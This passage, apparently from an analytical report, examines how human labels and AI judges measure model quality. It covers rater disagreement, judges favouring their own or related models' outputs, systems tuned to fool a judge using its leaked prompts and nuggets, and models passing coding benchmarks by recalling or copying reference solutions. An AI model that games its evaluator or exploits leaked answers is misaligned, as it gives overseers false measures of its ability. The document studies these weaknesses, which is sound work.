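All five tools disappointed the managers. One called the brain tool's outlines "atrocious" and complained that they included half the scalp. But when the managers displayed an outline by their own expert, they found patchy areas in that too, and argued at length about how each of them would have drawn it. Radiologists had several accepted methods for outlining tumours, which gave different results. The managers had the same trouble with bone age, because doctors use different atlases and the same doctor may read an X-ray differently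 on another day. One manager said they didn't know whether the radiologist who set the standard they were using was right.

Lebovitz and colleagues argue that the labels captured what experts concluded but not how they reach sound conclusions in practice. A radiologist reading a mammogram compares it with the patient's earlier images, and the profession regards skipping this as malpractice. The radiologists in the mammogram tool's study did not see earlier images, because the developers wanted them to have only the information the tool had. The study treats these readings as ground truth, yet it also lists biopsy results as the tool's reference standard. If the readings were instead the human performance that the tool beat by 0.11, the tool outperformed radiologists who lacked images they would normally use.

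The pilots don't show that expert labels caused the disappointment. A tool can do worse on another hospital's images even if its labels were perfect. For the two breast tools, the developers' standard was better than the hospital's, since a biopsy or a year of follow-up reveals more than a single radiologist's reading does. When the mammogram tool and the radiologist disagreed, the tool may sometimes have been right. One manager said that the model was wrong in many cases, and that the radiologist was too.

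The managers went ahead with the brain, bone and chest tools, although they still had no clear measure of their accuracy. Their existing method for measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything seemed an improvement, and an error in chest triage would only change a patient's place in the queue. They also changed labels to suit their own needs. For the chest pilot, they relabelled cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal" so that those cases would not crowd the urgent list.

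### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness. A rater misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button, and would answer differently on a second look. Collecting several labels for each item handles this well, because these slips tend to be scattered, so the majority label is reasonable evidence of the truth.

Missing knowledge is harder to fix. Raters who don't know that the county lets people register on election day may all call the post about 41,212 votes and 40,900 registered voters proof of fraud. Their kappa would be excellent, and adding more raters like them would only make the mistake look better supported. The team has to find raters who know more, or give the current ones the county's records. Until it does, the labels only show how the post looks to people who know as little as the raters do. In breast cancer, the missing knowledge may not exist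 until a year later.

Some questions have no single answer. *VariErr NLI* studies a task in which raters read two sentences and say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the first might be "The shop sold most of its stock" and the second "The shop has some stock left." A rater who takes "most" to mean "not all" will say that the second follows, but one who thinks a shop that sold everything also sold most of its stock will say that it doesn't. Extra raters would show how common each reading is, but a majority vote would discard that information.

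*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes how machine learning has long assumed that each item has one true label, and has often treated disagreement as noise to remove. It also reviews a newer view, which treats several labels for an item as a sample of how people see it. This view fits disagreement between people who see an item differently, but not disagreement caused by a rater clicking the wrong button, so a team has to work out which kind it has.

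*VariErr NLI* (2024) separates errors from legitimate disagreement by asking raters to explain each label and later to judge whether the explanations hold up. A label is an error if the rater who gave it no longer accepts it, and probably a legitimate reading if that rater still defends it. This should catch careless mistakes, but it won't catch a rater who is missing a fact, since that rater will sincerely defend the wrong label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to test statistically whether raters behave as though they were all aiming at one shared truth, or differ in stable, structured ways. The result helps a team decide whether to merge the labels, keep the whole spread, or model each rater separately.

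### The wrong judge can look best

Guerdan and colleagues explain how treating an open question as a closed one can distort judge validation, which tests an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones.

Suppose ten raters must label a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", and they split five to five. Five may have found it plainly toxic and five plainly harmless, or all ten may have thought either answer reasonable and picked one at random. If they could tick every answer they found reasonable, "toxic" would get five ticks in the first case and ten in the second. A platform that hides a comment when at least seven in ten people see a toxic reading would hide it only in the second case, but the forced choices are the same in both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the full sets of acceptable answers from forced choices unless the task provides an option for every combination,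 such as a "maybe" that raters are told to use when both answers fit.

An AI judge might be unsure about exactly the same comments as the raters but, when forced to choose, label them "toxic" where the raters tend to choose "not toxic". It will score badly for agreement even though it interprets the comments as people do. A worse judge that happens to decide uncertain cases the way people do can score higher.

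Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual forced-choice methods picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those their own method picked. This figure comes from the version of the study published at the NeurIPS conference, which covered 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models; the 34% given earlier for toxicity comes from another version. The choice of method can also nearly reverse the rankings. In a version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity when the comparison allowed for several reasonable answers, but second worst under forced choice.

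These rankings depend on an assumption about human raters. The datasets contained only their forced choices, so the researchers had to model which other answers they would have accepted. They used a parameter, β, for the chance that a rater who chose the negative answer (such as "not toxic") would also have accepted the positive one, and they tried the range of values they had measured in the AI judges. At low values, the best of the forced-choice measures did nearly as well as the new method. The new method did noticeably better once β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Nobody yet knows what β is for real raters on these tasks. Finding out would take fairly few ratings, since in the experiments a sample of 100 items with both kinds of rating worked almost as well as the full sets.

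### What independence adds

Two sets of labels can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in how useful they are for checking a particular model. So there can be reason to prefer human labels to a machine's, even though radiologists contradict one another, ImageNet has thousands of wrong labels, and on some tasks a language model may well be right as often as a crowd worker, or more often.

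In the earlier example, the model gets 100 of the company's 1,000 claims wrong, and the AI judge shares 80 of those mistakes. Suppose the judge also makes 20 mistakes of its own, so that its labels are 90% accurate, and that the human labels are 90% accurate too. The human mistakes are unrelated to the model's, so the two overlap on about 10 claims.

| | Human labels | AI judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
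| Accuracy of the labels | 90% | 90% |
| Claims on which they disagree with the model | 180 | 40 |
| Model's mistakes among those disagreements | 90 | 20 |
| Accuracy the company would report for the model | 82% | 96% |

Both reported figures are wrong, and the one from human labels is further from 90%. But someone who checks the sources for every disagreement will find 90 of the model's 100 mistakes using the human labels and only 20 using the judge's.

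The company can also repair the figure of 82%. If a gold set shows that its raters are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then

model's accuracy = (0.82 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.90

The same calculation for the AI judge gives (0.96 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 1.075, or an accuracy of 107.5%. The formula gives this impossible result because it assumes that the mistakes are unrelated.

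Human labels are rarely as independent as in this example. Models learn from text and labels that people produced, including their mistakes, and raters may use AI themselves. If people shared 50 of the model's mistakes instead of 10, the disagreements would contain only 50 of the model's 100 errors. That is still more than the judge's 20, but a team that pays for human labels should check how independent they are.

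## AI systems as judges of AI output

The AI judge in the company's example caught only 20 of the model's 100 mistakes. Whether real AI judges do as badly depends largely on what developers show them and which models they grade.

### From prompt to verdict

Any language model can serve as a judge. A developer sends the model a written request, called a prompt, and a program extracts the verdict from the reply. *TrustJudge* (2025) prints a typical prompt for comparing two answers to the same question. Its instructions are to act as an impartial judge, consider factors such as relevance, accuracy and depth, and give a brief explanation and then a verdict in square brackets (A, B, or C for a tie). The model is also instructed to ignore the answers' length, their order and the names of the assistants that wrote them.

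Such instructions don't always work, so developers often run each comparison twice with the answers swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from four companies and found that order now hardly affects their verdicts, but formatting affects them a lot. When the same content was presented in plain prose and in markdown (a notation for headings, lists and bold type), four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown. On 30 of these pairs, two people picked the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time.

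A judge can also score answers one at a time, which works much better with a rubric. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial modelling, a detailed rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and those of human experts from 0.20 to 0.62, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Even with the rubric, the judge gave higher scores than the experts did.

The most important choice may be what the judge sees besides the output. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but replied that the passages did not answer the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the error.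 The passages gave it something to check the reply against, as the county's tally sheet did for the judge of the vote count.

On a larger collection of claims, the researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Even the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it, although their prices differed more than tenfold.

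A reference answer doesn't always replace the source. It helped with questions that have a single answer, but for news summaries, placing a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. Perhaps the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. Kumar and his co-authors, who work for a company called Hosho, wrote down their predictions in advance. Only 32 of the 81 they tested met the numerical threshold they had set, so their measurements are more trustworthy than their theory.

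### How developers check a judge against people

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams usually build and validate a judge. A team chooses what to evaluate and by which criteria, tries models and prompts, settles on a version, scores everything with it, and reports how well the judge's scores correlate with some reference. The paper lists 45 questions that a team should answer along the way. One is whether the team changed its criteria after tuning the judge, in which case it needs fresh human labels to test the result.

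AI judges became popular after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. According to Soumik, they found that GPT-4's preferences agreed with people's more than 80% of the time. On 400 comparisons from the same benchmark, the best set-up in Soumik's own study reached 71.0% agreement, with a kappa of 0.549. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that judges have got worse, because Soumik counted a tie as a third possible verdict, so a judge that called a tie where the person had picked A was marked wrong.

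Results from 2025 and 2026 vary with the task. In finance, *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) compared AI judges with three professionals on a tenth of the items in 21 tasks and reported kappas from 0.64 to 0.84. *FinLFQA* (2025) gave GPT-4o the financial reports and the correct answer, and its overall scores correlated with human scores at 0.853. The correlation was only 0.630 for scores on whether the reports supported the answer's claims. In *ICBCBench* (2026), AI judges agreed with experts on 72.9% of comparisons between financial reports, which was more often than the experts agreed with each other. But the researchers had kept only 36 samples, on which at least two experts strongly agreed, so these may have been easier to judge than ordinary reports.

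Studies of AI grading in law have produced sharply different results. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that when three models sat a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, an AI grader's marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. For *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark on legal briefs, researchers had the ratings given by an AI judge and by human assessors rated in turn. For summarised arguments, the AI judge's ratings received an average score of 4.6, while the human assessors' ratings received averages between 2.4 and 4.2.

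Two judges can give similar average scores even when they agree poorly on individual items. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a phone assistant that answers students' questions about policies. People and a GPT-5.4 judge scored its answers from 0 to 2 for support in the source documents and, separately, for correctness.

| | Human average | Judge's average | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the sources | 1.632 | 1.667 | 0.400 |
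| Correct | 1.240 | 1.442 | 0.144 |

The judge's and the people's average scores for support are almost the same, but a kappa of 0.400 means that they often scored the same answer differently. Such a judge might still be adequate for estimating the assistant's overall quality, but it would be a poor way to decide which answers to withdraw, especially on correctness, where agreement was barely better than chance.

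### Why agreement is not accuracy

All these figures measure agreement, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human labels may be unreliable as ground truth. For true-or-false claims, simple algebra shows how much agreement and accuracy can differ.

Suppose a model is right about a claim with probability *a*, and a judge that labels the same claims is right with probability *b*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right with probability *ab*. Let *c* be the amount by which the true probability exceeds that, which statisticians call the covariance of their being right. Then

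P(both right) = *ab* + *c*

P(both wrong) = 1 − *a* − *b* + (*ab* + *c*) = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *c*

and adding the two gives

P(agree) = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + 2*c*

If both are right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, *c* is 0 and they agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of claims. If they make exactly the same mistakes, *c* is 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16 and they agree on every claim. If they never make the same mistake, *c* is −0.04 and they agree on 60%. Each is 80% accurate in all three cases.

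The same formula applies to validating a judge, with human raters in place of the model. If the raters are right on 80% of claims, a perfect judge agrees with them 80% of the time, while a judge that makes exactly the same mistakes agrees 100% of the time. A team that picks the judge with the highest agreement would pick the less accurate one.

Validating a judge against accurate human raters can still show that the judge is accurate. When two parties give different answers to a true-or-false question, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of claims on which they disagree. If the raters are right 80% of the time and the judge agrees with them on 80% of claims, its accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. If both figures are 95%, its accuracy is at least 90%.

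Comparing a judge with people can't show that the judge is fair to every model, because fairness also depends on which mistakes the judge shares with each model. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of claims, and two models, A and B, are each right about 80%. A makes all the mistakes the judge makes, and B makes none of them. If a company scores each model by its agreement with the judge, A gets 90% and B gets 70%. The models most likely to share a judge's mistakes are the judge itself and models related to it.

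### Judges marking their own answers

Researchers call a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs self-preference or self-bias. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models recognise their own text and favour it. They measured this favouritism by comparing the scores a judge gave its own outputs with those it gave other models' outputs. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Play Favorites* that a judge may score its own answers higher simply because they are better. Comparing the judge's scores with human scores doesn't solve the problem, since some judges are more lenient than people towards every model's outputs.

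Spiliopoulou and her co-authors, who worked at Amazon Web Services, tried to separate bias from quality with a regression. Leaving out constants that allow for lenient judges and for differences between criteria, their model is

judge's score = β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if another model of its family did)

Here β is how closely the judge's scores follow human ones, γ is the bonus for its own answers, and λ is the bonus for answers from related models. In the paper's example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer and 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 to its own.

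Nine models answered 596 prompts, which produced 5,364 answers. Three trained people and all nine models scored each answer on six criteria, such as completeness and helpfulness. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than their quality explained. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

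The judges' self-bias was small, about 0.02, but it matters because they scored nearly everything between 0.9 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only 0.02 apart.

These estimates depend on the human scores being a good measure of quality. If GPT-4o's answers really are better in ways that tired raters miss, the regression would count the judge's higher scores as favouritism. The researchers acknowledge that noise in human ratings can inflate the estimates. As a check, they replaced the human scores with scores from other models, never using a model family's scores as the reference for its own outputs, and got similar results. This rules out a quirk of these raters as the explanation, but not an error that people and models share.

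The nine models are old now, but the problem persists. In 2026, *FrontierFinance* left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one analysis because the corresponding judge showed significant bias towards its own work.

### Judges marking their students

Developers often train new models on answers that an existing model wrote. If the existing model or a closely related one then judges the new model, it may reward habits that the new model learned from those answers, even though no model is judging itself. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names this problem and distinguishes three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers: they are the same model, one was built from the other, or they belong to the same family.

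To measure preference leakage, a judge's bias towards models trained on its own answers, researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They then compared these students' answers on two benchmarks, with the teachers as judges. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 20% above that average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this percentage for the two students being compared, so a score of 0 means that the teachers did not, on average, favour their own students.

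| Teachers who also judged | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students are evenly matched on average, a score of 27.9% means that each wins about 64% of the time when its own teacher judges and 36% when the other teacher does.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could both be biased despite their scores near zero. If they favor the same kind of answer, each will overrate the other's student as much as its own, and the score can't detect that. This would also explain why both seem biased when the other judge is Gemini. The main experiment used no human verdicts, so it shows that the judges' preferences differ but not which judge was closer to what people want.

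Li and colleagues also mixed the synthetic answers with ones written by people or other models, and found that the leakage grew with the share of answers from the judge. Few developers publish their training data, so an outside evaluator often can't know whether a model was trained on answers from the judge that is grading it.

### Judges that can't answer, or that override the key

The obvious remedy for a biased judge is to give it the correct answer, and *No Free Labels* (2025) supports this. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study, people labeled 1,200 model responses, and judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving the judges good reference answers written by people greatly improved their agreement with the human labels and reduced self-preference.

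Giving the judge a reference answer works only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the reference answer might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II. For each question, they wrote one response that matched the original reference and one that matched the altered one. They told the judge to mark responses against the reference it received, so with the altered reference it should have passed Joyce John II and failed Buffon.

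They tried 13 judges on four sets of questions. The results were worst on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

| Judge | Accuracy with the original key | Accuracy with the altered key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

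Half the responses matched the key in each condition, so a judge that failed every response would score 50%, and GPT-4o did no better. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must have passed at least a quarter of the responses that contradicted the altered key. When the researchers altered a key to match a wrong answer that the judge had given, accuracy hardly fell. So the judges could follow the instructions, but often didn't when the key contradicted what they had learned in training.

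The paper calls this a fundamental limitation and finds that larger models are not reliably better. That seems too pessimistic, since by the paper's own figures GPT-5 lost less than three points on each of the four sets. Newer judges may well have mostly overcome the problem, but many evaluators use small, cheap models.

A judge is sometimes right to override the answer key. In many of the test sets that Northcutt and colleagues examined, a few percent of the labels were wrong, and a well-informed judge could correct some errors like these. But the score would then follow the key on some items and the judge's beliefs on others, with no record of which. And when the true answer is surprising, the judge and the model being tested may both believe the same common error, which the key is meant to catch.

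### How a good judge goes out of date

In 2026 the computer scientist Laura Dietz argued in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that even a well-validated judge can stop working because developers find it useful. She studies information retrieval, the field behind search engines. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a system searches for relevant documents and then uses a language model to write an answer from them.

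Her "co-adaptation spiral" begins when researchers test a judge on existing systems and find that it ranks them much as people do. Developers then build the same kind of judge into new systems, for example to pick the best passages or to filter training data. The new systems produce what the judge scores highly, so its scores no longer track human opinion as well as they did. Nobody notices, because everyone still cites the original validation. Companies may then adopt worse systems because they score better.

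The validation she has in mind took place at TREC, a long-running series of public tests for search systems. In 2024 participants entered 75 systems, and the organisers compared human assessments with those of UMBRELA, a program that uses a language model to rate how relevant a passage is to a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that people were stricter than UMBRELA but that both ranked the systems similarly, and concludes that the program can replace fully manual judgements.

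The usual measure of similarity between two rankings is Kendall's tau. For every pair of systems, one checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

The organisers' figure was 0.89. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recalculated it without the 15 weakest systems, which are easy to rank, and got 0.84. They then simulated the spiral by letting UMBRELA reorder the passages each system had found, and compared UMBRELA's ranking of the altered systems with the human ranking.

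| Systems compared | τ for the original systems | τ after reordering by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

A tau of −0.40 among five systems means that UMBRELA and the human assessors ranked seven of the ten pairs in opposite order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's assessments, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human assessments.

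Some of the fall in tau probably has an innocent explanation. Reordering every system's passages with the same program makes the systems more alike, and any method would struggle to rank systems whose scores differ by a few hundredths, especially with only 27 queries assessed by people. The table also shows that UMBRELA was already poor at ranking the top 20 systems before it was built into them. The inflated scores are harder to explain this way. They come from the most extreme case, in which the systems used the same labels that were later used to score them.

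Clarke and his team at Waterloo also tried to exploit the judge in practice. They entered a system that used a language model to choose its passages so that it would do well with an automatic assessor. The system ranked 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessment.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the same paper, and Dietz accepts it. When UMBRELA reordered the passages, human assessors also found that the systems consistently improved. In another of the Waterloo team's entries, reordering by a language model lifted TREC's baseline system from 9th place to 4th under human assessment. Developers therefore have a good reason to put judges in their systems, and telling them not to would make search worse, but the judges' success in this role spoils the measurement.

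Dietz lists four conditions for trusting an AI judge:

1. The judge is independent of the system it scores. They share no model family, prompts or training signals.
2. The judge answers narrow questions that people can inspect, such as whether an answer mentions a particular fact, instead of rating overall quality.
3. The evaluation rests on material made by people that a language model could not guess from the question.
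4. People keep checking the judge against new systems, with fresh material in each round.

An evaluator can arrange the last three, but independence depends on what other developers build. Dietz thinks safeguards such as panels of judges or varied prompts will eventually fail because developers can build them into their systems too, whereas they can't build in a human assessor in the same way. Developers do train models on past human judgements, so the difference is less sharp than she suggests, but they can't build in a person's verdict on an answer the system has not yet written.

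### An experiment with leaked evaluation secrets

Using nuggets combines Dietz's second and third conditions. A nugget is a fact that a good answer should contain, written as a question with its acceptable answers. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends that human experts decide which nuggets matter and language models do the tedious work of finding them in the answers being judged. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this protects an evaluation.

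They used a TREC task with 19 requests for reports, such as one about lawsuits and settlements over the weedkiller Roundup. Human assessors had read the relevant documents in Chinese, Russian or Farsi and written 10 to 20 nuggets for most requests without any help from AI. An AI judge called Auto-ARGUE checked each sentence of a report for nuggets and checked whether the cited documents supported it. Its main score was

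nugget recall = nuggets that the report covers ÷ all nuggets

The researchers built Crucible, a system that works the way the judge does. It reads the documents, writes its own nuggets, and assembles a report from sentences that cover them. The researchers then gave it two kinds of inside information.

The researchers first let Crucible use the judge's own prompts to discard, before finishing a report, every sentence whose citation the judge would have rejected. This raised its score for citation support by 18% to 20%, and a further filter raised the gain to between 24% and 33%. They then replaced Crucible's own nuggets with the human-written ones, which raised nugget recall by 44% to 59%. With both kinds of information, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. The researchers don't regard these scores as real achievements.

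A system that is given the nuggets can be expected to score high, but a system might also guess some of them. Crucible guessed at least one exactly, asking how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, and its sentences often covered other human nuggets by accident. The researchers expect more overlap where a language model proposes the nuggets and people only approve them. They did not measure how high a system could score by guessing alone, so 0.97 to 0.99 is an upper limit on the damage, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

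There is also little evidence on whether the reports really got better or worse. The team compared two reports on one topic, one with the inside information and one without, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts. One member found the citations in the filtered report more faithful and suggested that future systems use the filter.

Results from TREC's 2025 tests fit both views. In one task, filtering citations raised the automatic score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the approaches the team compared all ended up between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task, where people checked the citations, the approaches ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the scores varied much more when people did the checking.

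Nearly all the evidence for the spiral comes from Dietz and her collaborators, and all of it concerns search. But the same mechanism can occur wherever developers can copy the judge and have a score they want to raise.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's research

AI companies also use their own models to measure their progress. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. Its post on measuring the pace of AI development reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

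This arrangement fails Dietz's condition of independence, since the same family of models did the work and rated it. Whether Claude "led" a project is also partly a question of interpretation. Still, a rating model that overrated Claude equally throughout would have inflated the February figure too, and could hardly have turned a flat trend into a rise from under 1% to 26%. A bias that grew over those months could have, for instance if newer models describe their work in ways that the rating model rates more highly. People could check for this by rating a sample of the same projects from both months without seeing Claude's ratings.

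## How AI systems change the human reference

Checking Claude's ratings requires people whose judgements don't depend on Claude. Evaluators can't assume they have such people, because AI now affects many standards that they still call human. Language models help to correct answer keys that people wrote, and influence raters as they label.

### Correcting FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them for Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that tracks AI progress. A model submits its answer as a short program, and software compares the program's output with the answer key.

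When Epoch AI had a random sample of FrontierMath problems reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 had errors that needed correcting. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review.

Version 2 followed on 12 June. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%. The earlier figure also counted errors that needed correcting, so the second reviewers probably missed most of the errors.

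AI therefore found many of the suspect problems, and people were to make the final decisions. Epoch was scoring other developers' models, but one of those developers was its main funder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50 of these. There is no clear sign that this access raised OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which predates the correction, reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems OpenAI could see in Tiers 1–3 and 42% on the others. In Tier 4, the hardest set, it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

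Epoch doesn't name the models that flagged the problems in its notices. Their identities matter because a model that flags problems it "failed" will tend to find the errors that lowered its score.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings similar. The size of the rise is less certain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing firm's article that combines figures from several leaderboards, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35.4% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after it. On the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, 35.4% is 17 solved. If the model kept all 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. That is still slightly below the new score, so the two runs probably also differed in luck or settings.

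### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. Each of its 500 problems comes from an issue reported in an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether the repaired code works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The company chose them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct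 repair that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

People made the final judgments here too, but the results of o3, one of the models under test, determined which problems they reviewed. An audit like this is good at finding tests that reject correct repairs, but it tends to miss tests that accept wrong ones, because o3 would have passed those. The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems audited. The 82 problems it represents are 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500, and this audit did not cover the other 362.

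The results also counted against OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remembered of the benchmark. All of them could reproduce the reference repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, so they had evidently seen this material in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro.

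OpenAI later audited that benchmark as well, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each task and could run its code, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken. In the other, five engineers assessed each task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

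The engineers had to form an opinion from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the AI analysis. This order protects against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The engineers found more faults than the researcher who worked from the agents' summaries. The largest gap was in lax tests, which let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers identified these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

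Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an outside audit of the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This count is narrower than OpenAI's because it leaves out tasks with lax tests, which are easy to "solve".

Broken tasks can also raise scores. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests could explain about 69 of these. To pass the rest, the model must have guessed or known details missing from the task, or found the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some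 models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

### Why checking only disagreements raises a score

An audit that checks an answer key only where a good model disagrees with it raises the model's score, even if every correction is right. Those disagreements are still a sensible place to look, because many of the key's errors show up there.

Suppose 60 of the company's 1,000 true-or-false labels are wrong. Models A and B each judge 900 claims correctly, 860 of the 940 with correct labels and 40 of the 60 with wrong ones. On the other 20 wrongly labelled claims, each model's answer is wrong but matches the label, so it is marked correct. Both models therefore score (860 + 20) ÷ 1,000 = 88%, two percentage points below their true accuracy.

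The company now checks the 120 claims on which A disagrees with the key, and corrects the 40 wrong labels among them. A gains 40 claims and scores 92%. A also keeps its credit for the 20 claims on which it made the same mistake as the key, because nobody checked those.

The effect on B's score depends on which claims B gets wrong. Suppose B is right about the 20 claims that A and the key both get wrong. Then it is right about only 20 of the 40 corrected claims. B gains credit for those 20 but loses the credit it used to get for sharing the key's mistakes on the other 20, so its score stays the same.

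| | Score with the old key | Score after checking A's disagreements | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 92% | 90% |
| Model B | 88% | 88% | 90% |

For a true-or-false task and an audit without mistakes, the general rule is

A's score after the audit = A's true accuracy + share of claims on which A and the key are both wrong

The last term is the shared error again. Auditing only A's disagreements with the key can never lower A's score, because each correction turns a miss into a hit. To remove the bias, the company would have to check the 880 claims on which A and the key agree, or at least a random sample of them.

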